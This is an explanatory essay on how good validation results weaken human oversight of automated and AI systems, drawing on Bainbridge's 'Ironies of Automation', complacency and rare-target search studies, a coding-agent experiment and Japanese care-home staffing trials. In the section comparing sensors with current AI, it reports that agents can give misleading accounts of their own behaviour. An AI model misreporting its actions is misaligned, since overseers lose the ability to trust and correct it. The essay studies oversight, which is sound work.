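# How successful validation of AI systems weakens the human oversight meant to accompany them

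## What does it mean for success to weaken oversight?

Organisations that give consequential work to an AI system usually have a person check it. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already read, an engineer approves a change that a coding program proposes, and a care worker walks the corridor at night even though there are sensors under the mattresses. These arrangements rely on two safeguards, validation and human oversight. Validation is testing that aims to show a system works well enough to use, such as a clinical trial or a government pilot. Human oversight is people watching the system's work with the authority, time and skill to catch and correct its errors. Good test results, followed by years of good service, may weaken that oversight.

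Oversight requires more than having a person present. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene, and it succeeds to the extent that harm becomes rarer or milder. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and must then have permission to act and an action that works. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) similarly argues that when a checkpoint for a software agent requires only approval or rejection, a person can satisfy it without understanding any of the output.

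Validated systems still need human oversight because a trial covers only the cases that arise while it runs. An error that occurs once in 10,000 nights has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in a trial of 1,000. Conditions also change after the trial, and Gaube and colleagues list model drift, a gradual loss of performance over time, among the reasons for keeping people involved. AI agents carry out many steps without instructions for each, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no test can list every possible sequence of actions, because developers built agents to be flexible. The European Union's AI Act follows the same reasoning. In the European Commission's text, Article 14 directs human oversight of high-risk systems particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. This duty applies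 from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Many trials keep the usual human check, or a human backup, in place. These supervised trials measure the system and the people together. Only a reduced-supervision trial measures what happens with fewer human checks.

### A care home at night

In some Japanese care facilities, a single worker handles everything from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. (Government of Japan, 2021). Without sensors, that worker looks into each room at set intervals. Paramount Bed sells Nemuri SCAN, a sheet-shaped sensor that goes under the mattress, detects body movement and shows on a screen whether each resident is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed. *The Impact of Monitoring Device*, the registration of a randomised trial in Japanese homes, describes a comparison between homes where staff can follow residents without entering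 their rooms and homes where staff keep making physical checks.

Shizuoka City's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report on digital tools in care work, describes how a care home might use the device. Staff make rounds every two hours instead of every hour. Hourly rounds continue for residents who are dying, feverish or breathing badly, who sleep poorly and keep getting up, who have had a recent accident, or who are likely to fall. Staff change and reposition residents as before. The home that asked for advice wanted fewer rounds because workers had to lean in close to tell whether a sleeping resident was breathing, which sometimes woke the resident.

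### Three routes from success to a weaker check

After the sensors have worked well for a year, the night worker may glance at the screen less often, or read "asleep" beside a room number and not look in. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its remaining errors warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself.

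To establish this route, an experimenter has to vary the system's reliability, hold the people and their workload steady, and measure the detection probability, which is the chance that a human checker catches a system error. Counting glances is not enough, because the experimenter must first work out how much checking the errors warranted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each pattern of attention. People working with constant, highly reliable automation did incur higher penalties, but they became more efficient over time, which fits poorly with complacency as the explanation. Workload also matters. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found complacency where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and a lone night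 worker has many such tasks.

Institutions can also decide to remove the check, even when everyone is paying attention. The home halves its rounds and may later halve its night roster. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare has estimated how many more residents each night worker could cover with a sensor on every bed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same shift in computer security, where people go from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to receiving a summary afterwards. When a program repairs a flaw in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck and the organisation removes it.

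Evidence that an institution reduced human oversight because of good validation results comes mostly from documents that record the old and new rules, the date of the trial, and the reasons decision-makers gave. A shortage of staff or money might have ended the human check anyway. Comparing the institution with others that had the same shortage but not the good results would help separate these causes, though it wouldn't show whether more errors got through.

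Staff may also lose the skill they need for checking because a machine now does the work that exercised it, which is called deskilling. A worker who seldom looks closely at sleeping residents may get worse at telling which of them is unwell. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish deskilling from cases where an expert defers to the machine or has not been following the situation, since such experts may still have the skill. Testing people with the machine switched on cannot separate these cases from deskilling, so researchers need to measure unaided performance, ideally by testing the same people before and after the machine is introduced and comparing them with colleagues who kept practising. In the best-known clinical result, doctors found less during colonoscopies without AI after their clinics had introduced it, but the study was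 observational, and changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

The routes can feed one another, and Gan and Gan show how this might happen among people who foresee it. In their model an organisation chooses how much human skill, K, to maintain alongside an automated checker of precision G. Write m for the probability of missing an error while the checker works. The argument turns on one condition:

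∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

Extra skill prevents fewer misses when the checker is better. The last hour of practice then costs more than it saves, so an organisation minimising its costs cuts it. In a numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, against 86.8 per cent for the organisation with the least informative one. But it keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails it detects 21.5 per cent of errors, against 75.0 per cent for the organisation with the poorer tool. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a real workplace. A better checker also doesn't always reduce the value of skill, since some tools make expert interpretation more valuable.

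### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation undermines its own supervisor is much older than current AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave it its standard form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process control with examples from aircraft. The paper begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and wants to eliminate them from the system. People keep only the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate, which amount to watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

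Taking over a process from automation requires practice. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators are asked to take over when something has probably gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

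Knowledge also fades without use, since people recall more easily what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. They also need to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that operators on manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding, but an operator who must act quickly in an emergency does not have that time. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would have no comparable experience.

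Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, the monitor has no adequate standard for judging the computer's answer. Bainbridge called monitoring in this situation "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

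Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and on industrial experience, and did not measure a workforce before and after automation. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites supporting evidence from before her paper, an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators noticed failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. It also points to accidents since 1983 that illustrate the problems she described. Bainbridge herself noted limits to her argument. Operators stay in practice where alarms are frequent. At one plant she knew of, the operators did not seem complacent, because managers had to be present on the night shift to stop them switching the process to manual. The problems she predicted arise in work where people rarely intervene and no longer practise. A care worker who still washes, turns and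 talks to residents every day probably loses skill more slowly than someone in a control room.

### Harmful weakening and justified reduction

Less checking is not harmful in itself. In a care home, for example, night rounds wake residents and take staff away from others who need help. What matters is how often errors reach someone, which is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss.

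In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 nights and staff catch 80 per cent of them, so 2 get through. A better system makes only 2 errors in the same period, but staff have relaxed and catch half, so 1 gets through. Residents are safer even though staff catch a smaller share of the errors. If a faulty update then pushes the number of errors back up to 10, 5 get through, compared with 2 when staff were more alert.

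Weakened oversight is harmful when people can no longer catch enough of the system's remaining errors, including those it makes after conditions change. Reducing oversight is justified when someone has good evidence that harm will stay acceptably low with fewer checks, and would find out if it didn't. Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for this by requiring oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". What counts as acceptable depends on the goal. In Gan and Gan's illustration, guaranteeing that at least half of all errors are caught during any breakdown costs the organisation with the best checker about 15 per cent more than its cheapest plan, so an organisation that considers only average cost would not choose the guarantee.

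Shizuoka's two-hourly rounds look like a reasonable attempt at a justified reduction, because the hourly check stays where the danger is greatest. The same document's longer-term goal is to drop rounds for residents when staff can confirm by sensor that they are safe. That is harder to defend, because the manufacturer, Paramount Bed, warns on its *Nemuri SCAN* page that the product detects body movement and advises against using it as a life-related monitoring device.

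The opposite mistake is to keep a check that catches nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Removing such a check might reduce safety only slightly, and having a full staff of overseers is weak evidence that oversight is intact.

### From sensors and autopilots to current AI

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns bed sensors, autopilots and older software. Findings about attention carry over to current AI if the person still has to watch a system that is nearly always right while other urgent work competes for their time. Those about skill carry over if the AI takes away the practice that formed the checker's judgement and nothing replaces it. The institutional route probably depends on the fewest conditions, since it requires only that checks cost money and that somebody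 has the power to drop them.

Overseeing AI systems is in some ways harder than overseeing automation in a cockpit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a language model's output often has no single correct answer to check against, that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. A bed sensor is easier to check because it shows one of only a few states and a worker can open the door and look.

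Other differences help human oversight. A code change can often wait until morning, unlike a failing aircraft, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. Lumbroso notes that a second AI model increasingly vets an agent's requests, which may catch errors that a tired reviewer would miss but also gives the reviewer less practice. But AI suppliers often replace their models, so staff who trust a system because of its record may be relying on the record of a version no longer in use.

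## Why do people check a reliable system less carefully?

A night worker in a care home who stops looking into rooms may have learned to trust the sensor that monitors residents because it has been right for a year. This trust should grow with the system's record and shrink when the system fails. Or the worker may miss a resident in trouble because such trouble is rare. If so, people would miss rare events even without a machine to trust. The worker may also be saving effort sensibly, since another walk down the corridor finds nothing on almost every night and other residents are ringing. A worker who reasons this way should look more often when the stakes rise or the other work eases. Automation bias, which means accepting what the screen shows instead of looking, could appear on the sensor's first night, even with signs of illness in plain view.

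An employer who wants more careful checks needs to know which explanation applies. Extra pay for caught errors might sway people who have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, but it would probably help less if the cause is limited attention.

### Steady machines and competing work

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants caught. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either low or high for some participants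 and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine stayed equally reliable throughout were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept switching between more and less reliable. The rarity of failures doesn't readily explain the gap, because some people in the constant group had a routine that missed many malfunctions. Learned trust fits better, since people whose routine keeps changing have a recurring reason to check it again.

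The researchers also had people monitor the system with no other task. These participants caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. So a steady record does not by itself stop people from looking. It seems to affect where they look when they also have something else to do. People sensibly saving effort would behave the same way, because every glance at the gauges takes time from the tracking task. The result doesn't contradict the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on, in which attention declined after about half an hour, because each session here ended at about that point.

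A drop within 20 minutes in a desktop simulation is quite different from the slow decline that a care home might see over a year. But experience does not seem to prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports it in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Rare errors

A person checking a validated system is looking for errors that are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that rarity makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for in visual searches. According to Wolfe's own account in Scientific American, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, searchers missed about 20 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and about 40 per cent when only 2 per cent did. The searchers had no automated help, so neither trust in a machine nor automation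 bias can explain the increase.

Wolfe's group also inserted test cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service in Boston. In published studies, the miss rate in breast screening is around 20 or 30 per cent, and Wolfe suggests that about half of those misses may happen because cancer is rare, rather than because the image is poor or the radiologist careless. Wolfe extrapolated this from cases chosen for the study, which did not measure the hospital's overall performance.

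People are much more likely to miss items that are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. When a kind of item appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, players spotted it in 92 per cent of cases. They spotted the 30 rarest kinds, which each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, in only 27 per cent of cases. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, noted that about one mammography exam in 100 shows cancer, but any particular marker of cancer can be ten times rarer. AI errors may follow the same pattern. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases but can be wrong in many different ways, a checker might see any one kind of mistake only once in several thousand cases.

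Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises evidence that when targets are rare, people give up sooner on images without a target and want stronger evidence before they report one. Eye-tracking studies fit the finding that people give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

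The demand for stronger evidence is partly good statistics. Write p for the share of images that contain a target. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should report a target only when what they see is more likely with a target than without one by at least this factor:

(1 − p) / p

The factor is 1 when half the images contain a target and 49 when 2 per cent do. A searcher who applies the higher standard makes fewer false alarms and misses more targets, but makes the fewest possible mistakes overall. That standard is wrong when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm. If a miss does 49 times as much damage, the factor at 2 per cent should fall back to 1.

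If people were only calculating in this way, changing the rewards should change their behaviour to match. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, tested this by varying both how much targets were worth and how often they appeared. People found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect on the search. Incentives therefore explain only some of the misses. Wolfe goes further and argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the rest.

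The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Some laboratory misses are hasty slips, which people catch when they can correct their last answer. Rarity should therefore matter less where a mistake is obvious to anyone who looks. For example, a care worker who opens the door should be less likely to miss a mistake than a programmer looking for one wrong line in a long change.

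### Saving effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a model in which a better machine can lead to worse decisions although nobody misjudges anything. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is strong (q = 1) or weak (q = 0). A machine gives a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes the machine's precision. At a = 1 the score carries no information, and as a grows the score comes to settle the matter. The recruiter can follow the machine for nothing, or can pay an effort cost C and be certain of the right answer. The effort is worth paying only when the machine leaves enough doubt:

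C ≤ P(q = 1 | s) ≤ 1 − C

If strong and weak candidates are equally common, the probability in the middle is

P(q = 1 | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

Greater precision pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. The machine makes fewer mistakes, but more of those it does make go unexamined. With an effort cost of 0.2, chosen as an illustration, the formulas imply these results:

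| Machine right when used alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 89% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.8% |

The recruiter gains from every improvement in the machine, because the saved effort is worth more to the recruiter than the lost accuracy. An employer who cares only about correct decisions would prefer the 65 per cent machine to any other in the table. Much of the dispute over complacency depends on this difference in interests, since a person can rationally save effort while somebody else bears the consequences of the errors.

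Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired at their usual hourly rates with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured this ability, so every decision had a known right answer. Each recruiter was randomly assigned to work with no AI, or with one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, right about 85 per cent of the time, or practically perfect. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI and with feedback on each decision. The main analysis used the remaining 32 applications and left out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

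Recruiters followed the AI that was 85 per cent accurate in about 74 per cent of cases, and the one that was 75 per cent accurate in about 53 per cent. Those with the less accurate AI also spent around 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 20 for recruiters working alone. Dell'Acqua concluded that the better AI had made recruiters less attentive and their assessments less accurate.

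The results support part of that conclusion. On the yes-or-no decision, recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, about 74.4 per cent with the better AI and about 75.4 per cent with the worse one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p of about 0.5), and it was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. The timing results are more secure, but they don't quite show people becoming less careful. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent longer.

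Collins (2024), in a critique of the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the better AI would have scored 85 per cent if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. They scored about 74 per cent, so in every 100 applications they must have overruled correct advice about 11 more times than they corrected wrong advice. Human oversight apparently introduced inaccuracies here, as Gaube and colleagues warn it can. Collins also noted that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes", so the wording might have produced the effect. Collins expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort will.

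The model also assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but in the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua notes that the tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without perfecting it, but that holds only if the person can improve on the machine's answer. More experienced recruiters apparently could. They departed from the advice more often, which helped them with the 75 per cent accurate AI and hurt them with the perfect one.

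Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters does not separate trust from effort. People need an estimate of the machine's reliability to save effort sensibly, and trust supplies that estimate. The recruiters were told the AI's accuracy and could also learn it from eight practice cases, so the stated figure and their experience varied together. To separate trust from effort, an experimenter would have to keep the stated accuracy fixed while changing the recent run of successes and failures, and in another condition change only the payment for catching an error.

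### Taking the machine's word

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as doing nothing because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, such as acting on wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that training and instructions do not prevent it and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The review treats it as overlapping with complacency because attention is central to both. Unlike complacency, automation bias can arise without a long run of success and can persist when the person has contrary evidence in front of them.

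An experiment with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software by itself, comes close to isolating that pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed the automatic checks supplied with the task, and a comment named the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants could submit their work only once it passed the checks, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

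In one task, an agent wrote code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Participants handed over faulty code 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

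Many participants seem to have treated the passed check as settling the question. One said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". That is close to automation bias. Rare errors cannot explain these misses, since the agent's first version was wrong in four tasks out of six, and participants had no long record of success to lull them. Some people probably also lacked the knowledge to find the silent defects, as self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of them and beginners 17 per cent. Effort mattered too. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve more. Programmers responsible for a real billing system might check more carefully.

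The study also provides weak evidence that trust returns quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and across the whole study participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one (39 and 40 per cent), so the quick relapse needs a larger test. It does match what several regular AI users told the researchers in earlier interviews. One described checking the work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

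Feedback seems to have helped more than a single failure did. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants went beyond the compulsory check about 92 per cent of the time in the first round and about 91 per cent in the second, but in the second they chose better tests and understood the results better.

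Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing, 62 per cent against 43, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that judges oversight by activity would therefore learn little about how well people check.

Having an AI explain its recommendations does not reliably make people check them more carefully. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In later work with language models, people were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A fluent explanation can therefore increase automation bias if the reader has nothing to check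 it against.

### When checking less is sensible

These findings could be evidence of sensible behaviour rather than a fault, since checking takes time and finds fewer errors when a system is good. Several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which left them time for other things. The flight-simulation study that scored patterns of attention found that people with reliable automation became more efficient, as you would expect if they were saving effort sensibly. Collins would go further and take people out of simple prediction tasks altogether.

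An illustrative example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose staff review 10,000 cases:

| Situation | Error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 5% | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Better system, relaxed staff | 0.5% | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Old error rate returns, staff still relaxed | 5% | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

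Moving to the better system cuts the errors that get through from 100 to 30, although staff are only half as likely to catch each one. Even if nobody checked, 50 would get through, half as many as before. Staff used to catch one error for every 25 cases they reviewed, but with the better system they catch one for every 500, so it would be odd if they kept up the same effort. Whether the check is still worth doing depends on how much harm an error does.

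As in the earlier care-home example, the trouble comes when errors become common again. Relaxed staff then let through 300 errors, three times as many as under the original system. Because they let through 60 per cent of errors, they do worse than the original arrangement even before the error rate returns to its old level, once it passes about 1.7 per cent, a little over three times the better system's rate.

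The saving also looks smaller compared with what alert staff would achieve using the same better system. If they still caught 80 per cent of errors, 10 per 10,000 cases would get through when the system works well and 100 when it works badly. Relaxing therefore lets through 20 more errors when the system works well and 200 more when it works badly. A person deciding each day how hard to look notices the effort saved, but probably not the 200 extra errors.

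Deciding sensibly how much to check also depends on knowing the error rate, and people who check less carefully have poor information about it. If nobody else reports the missed errors, staff who catch 20 of the 50 errors in 10,000 cases will put the error rate at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.5. The lower figure seems to justify checking even less, which lowers the count again. Staff also can't rely on feeling that they were careful, because people in the coding experiment were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. In the search experiments, rewards did not fully overcome the effect of rarity, so people may keep overlooking rare errors even after being told how much those errors matter.

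However, the figure of 300 assumes that staff don't react. If they went on catching 40 per cent, the errors they caught would rise from 20 to 200, and anyone keeping count would notice. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that people stay more alert when a machine's reliability varies, and half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure were fixed. Complacency may correct itself, at least for a while, when errors are obvious, but it is more dangerous when errors pass the usual checks. If all 450 additional errors were of that kind and staff caught none of them, 480 errors would get through, and staff would still be catching 20, as they did when the system was working well.

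## How did trials in Japanese care homes lead to lower staffing requirements?

The number of people on duty at night limits how much human oversight a care home can provide, because even attentive staff can look into only so many rooms. Japan's national government sets minimum staffing. Since 2018 it has lowered the requirement several times for homes with monitoring sensors, usually citing trials as evidence.

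The basic standard is a staffing ratio of 3:1, meaning three residents who need care for each full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse. A higher ratio means fewer staff. The standard counts staff across all shifts, so a home with 90 such residents needs 30 full-time posts but has far fewer staff on duty at any moment. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four posts, assuming a 40-hour week. A separate rule sets the number of workers on duty at night.

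### Night staffing from 2018 to 2024

Special nursing homes, which care for older people with heavy needs, could earn a bonus by having one more worker at night than the minimum. In 2018 the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare made a small first concession by agreeing to accept 0.9 of an extra worker instead. The ministry's one-page summary of the change, *介護ロボットの活用の促進*, gives two conditions: sensors for at least 15 per cent of residents, and a committee to ensure that staff used them safely and well.

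In 2021 the ministry cut the required sensor coverage to 10 per cent of residents, so a home with 60 residents needed six sensors instead of nine. It explained its reasoning in *介護現場の生産性向上の推進（改定の方向性）* (2023), a paper for the committee that advises on care fees. In a 2020 trial, homes had sensors for 9.6 per cent of residents on average, and work time per night worker fell by 5.7 per cent. The ministry counted this as a 5 per cent saving for the basic worker and another 5 per cent for the extra one, or a tenth of a worker in total.

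The 2021 revision also lowered the night minimum itself, according to the ministry's *令和３年度介護報酬改定の概要*. The change applied to traditional special nursing homes, which are not divided into small living units. If every bed had a sensor and every night worker carried an intercom or similar device, a home with 26 to 60 residents needed 1.6 workers instead of 2. For 61 to 80 residents the minimum fell from 3 to 2.4, and for 81 to 100 it fell from 4 to 3.2. Homes first had to try the arrangement for at least three months, and they had to keep visiting residents who needed a visit at night.

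In practice, 1.6 workers means one person works the whole night and another starts late or leaves early. Over a nine-hour night, the first worker could be alone for about three and a half hours. The rule requires at least one worker at all times, or two in homes with more than 60 residents, so one person may be responsible for up to 60 residents during those hours.

The ministry based this larger cut on homes with full sensor coverage, where work time per resident had fallen by 25.7 per cent. It reduced the requirement by only 20 per cent, partly because the savings varied from worker to worker. It also fitted a curve to data from 26 homes. If x is the share of residents with sensors and T is the time in minutes that night staff spent on direct care and rounds, the curve is:

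T = 150.23x² − 236.06x + 327.66

The estimated time is 328 minutes with no sensors, 306 with sensors on 10 per cent of beds, 247 with sensors on 50 per cent and 242 with sensors on every bed. Putting sensors on the second half of the beds would therefore save only about five minutes, though it may still matter for safety.

The outcome measured here is staff time, including time spent on rounds. A worker who looks into fewer rooms therefore counts as more efficient, whether or not the sensors catch what the worker would have seen. To know whether oversight had weakened, the ministry would also have needed data on detection, such as how often and how quickly staff found residents who had fallen or become ill.

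In 2024 the ministry extended the lower night minimum to geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation and medical care. Its evidence came from six facilities where two people normally covered a floor. During a five-day study, one of them took on more residents while the other helped when necessary. The ministry's figures follow this calculation, where n is the number of residents assigned to the main worker and h is the number of minutes of help:

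minutes per resident = (600 + h) / n

In one facility, the main worker went from 21 residents to 42 and needed only six minutes of help, so the time per resident fell from 28.6 minutes to 14.4. Most of that fall came from dividing the same 600-minute shift among twice as many residents. The amount of help the main worker needed is more informative, and it varied greatly. In another facility, the main worker took on 20 residents instead of 10, and a colleague spent 192 minutes helping.

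The ministry reported that staff time per resident had fallen by 29.3 per cent across the six facilities. The calculation would give the same result whether the sensors had made some work unnecessary or residents had received less care. A ministry slide on the resulting rule, *介護老人保健施設等における見守り機器等を導入した場合の夜間における人員配置基準の緩和*, shows the night-time minimum falling from 2 workers to 1.6, with much the same conditions as in 2021.

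### Sompo Care's proposal

These concessions applied only to nights. Sompo Care, a large care-home operator, wanted to change the 3:1 standard itself. On 20 December 2021 it told a working group of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council that homes using digital tools could maintain the quality of care with fewer staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023). News reports at the time mentioned a move to 4:1.

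In June 2022 the cabinet instructed the ministry to test the idea in private care homes that already used such methods. The instruction, which the ministry reproduced in *テクノロジー活用等による生産性向上の取組に係る効果検証について（参考資料）* (2023), was to find out whether homes could maintain quality and reduce the burden on staff with staffing below the standard. The cabinet did not commit to relaxing the standard, but it required the ministry to reach a decision by the end of the 2023 fiscal year.

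### What the trials did and found

The first trial ran for about five months in 2022 in 12 of Sompo Care's own homes. It tested a reorganisation of the work and did not compare homes with and without monitoring sensors and record-keeping software, which all 12 already had. Some care workers moved into a support role the company called the "Q line", where they prepared meals, cleaned rooms and made beds while their colleagues concentrated on physical care. Bathing equipment let one worker do a job that had taken two, and machines turned residents whom staff had previously turned every two hours. Messages on work devices replaced daily handover meetings.

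In 2023 the ministry tried the approach for about two months in five homes belonging to three other companies. The table gives the ratios for all 17 homes and the ministry's short descriptions of how questionnaire scores changed. The "after" ratios count Q-line workers as staff.

| Home | Ratio before | Ratio after | Staff strain | Residents' wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.66 | 3.25 | Eased | Better |
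| B | 2.98 | 3.30 | About the same | Better |
| C | 2.31 | 2.91 | Slightly worse | Better |
| D | 2.67 | 3.06 | About the same | About the same |
| E | 2.80 | 3.13 | Eased | About the same |
| F | 2.10 | 2.72 | Eased | About the same |
| G | 2.40 | 2.97 | Eased | About the same |
| H | 2.28 | 2.87 | Eased | Better |
| I | 2.42 | 2.68 | Slightly worse | About the same |
| J | 2.36 | 2.67 | About the same | About the same |
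| K | 2.52 | 2.78 | Eased | Better |
| L | 2.35 | 2.32 | Eased | Better |
| **First trial, all 12** | **2.49** | **2.88** | | |
| M | 2.76 | 3.07 | Worse | Worse |
| N | 2.68 | 2.68 | Worse | Partly worse |
| O | 2.65 | 2.74 | About the same | Much better |
| P | 2.67 | 2.70 | Eased | Better |
| Q | 2.89 | 3.08 | Eased | Worse |
| **Second trial, all 5** | **2.73** | **2.86** | | |

The first trial reduced working staff per resident by about 14 per cent and the second by about 5 per cent. Because every home started with more staff than the law required, most still met the 3:1 standard at the end. Only six homes finished above 3:1, and they provide the most direct evidence on whether the standard could be lower.

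Four of the six homes belonged to Sompo Care, and none of those four reported worse scores for staff or residents. Residents' wellbeing got worse in the other two, M and Q, which were both in the second trial. Staff at M said the trial had ended before people were used to the equipment and that residents had since settled. Q said it had not had time to fully reorganise its work. These explanations are plausible, since two months is short, but Sompo Care's results may also depend on something about the company that others cannot easily copy.

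In the first trial, the ministry reported that daytime work by care staff had fallen to 76 per cent of the original total. But Q-line workers did another 17 per cent and care assistants 1 per cent, so total daytime work fell only to 94 per cent. Night work fell to 87 per cent, partly because the homes had moved some night tasks into the day. The share of working time spent on direct care rose from 43 to 49 per cent during the day but fell from 34 to 30 per cent at night.

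In other equipment trials that year, sensors saved each night worker about 17 minutes of direct care and rounds, but using one type of lifting machine added about 12 minutes to the work.

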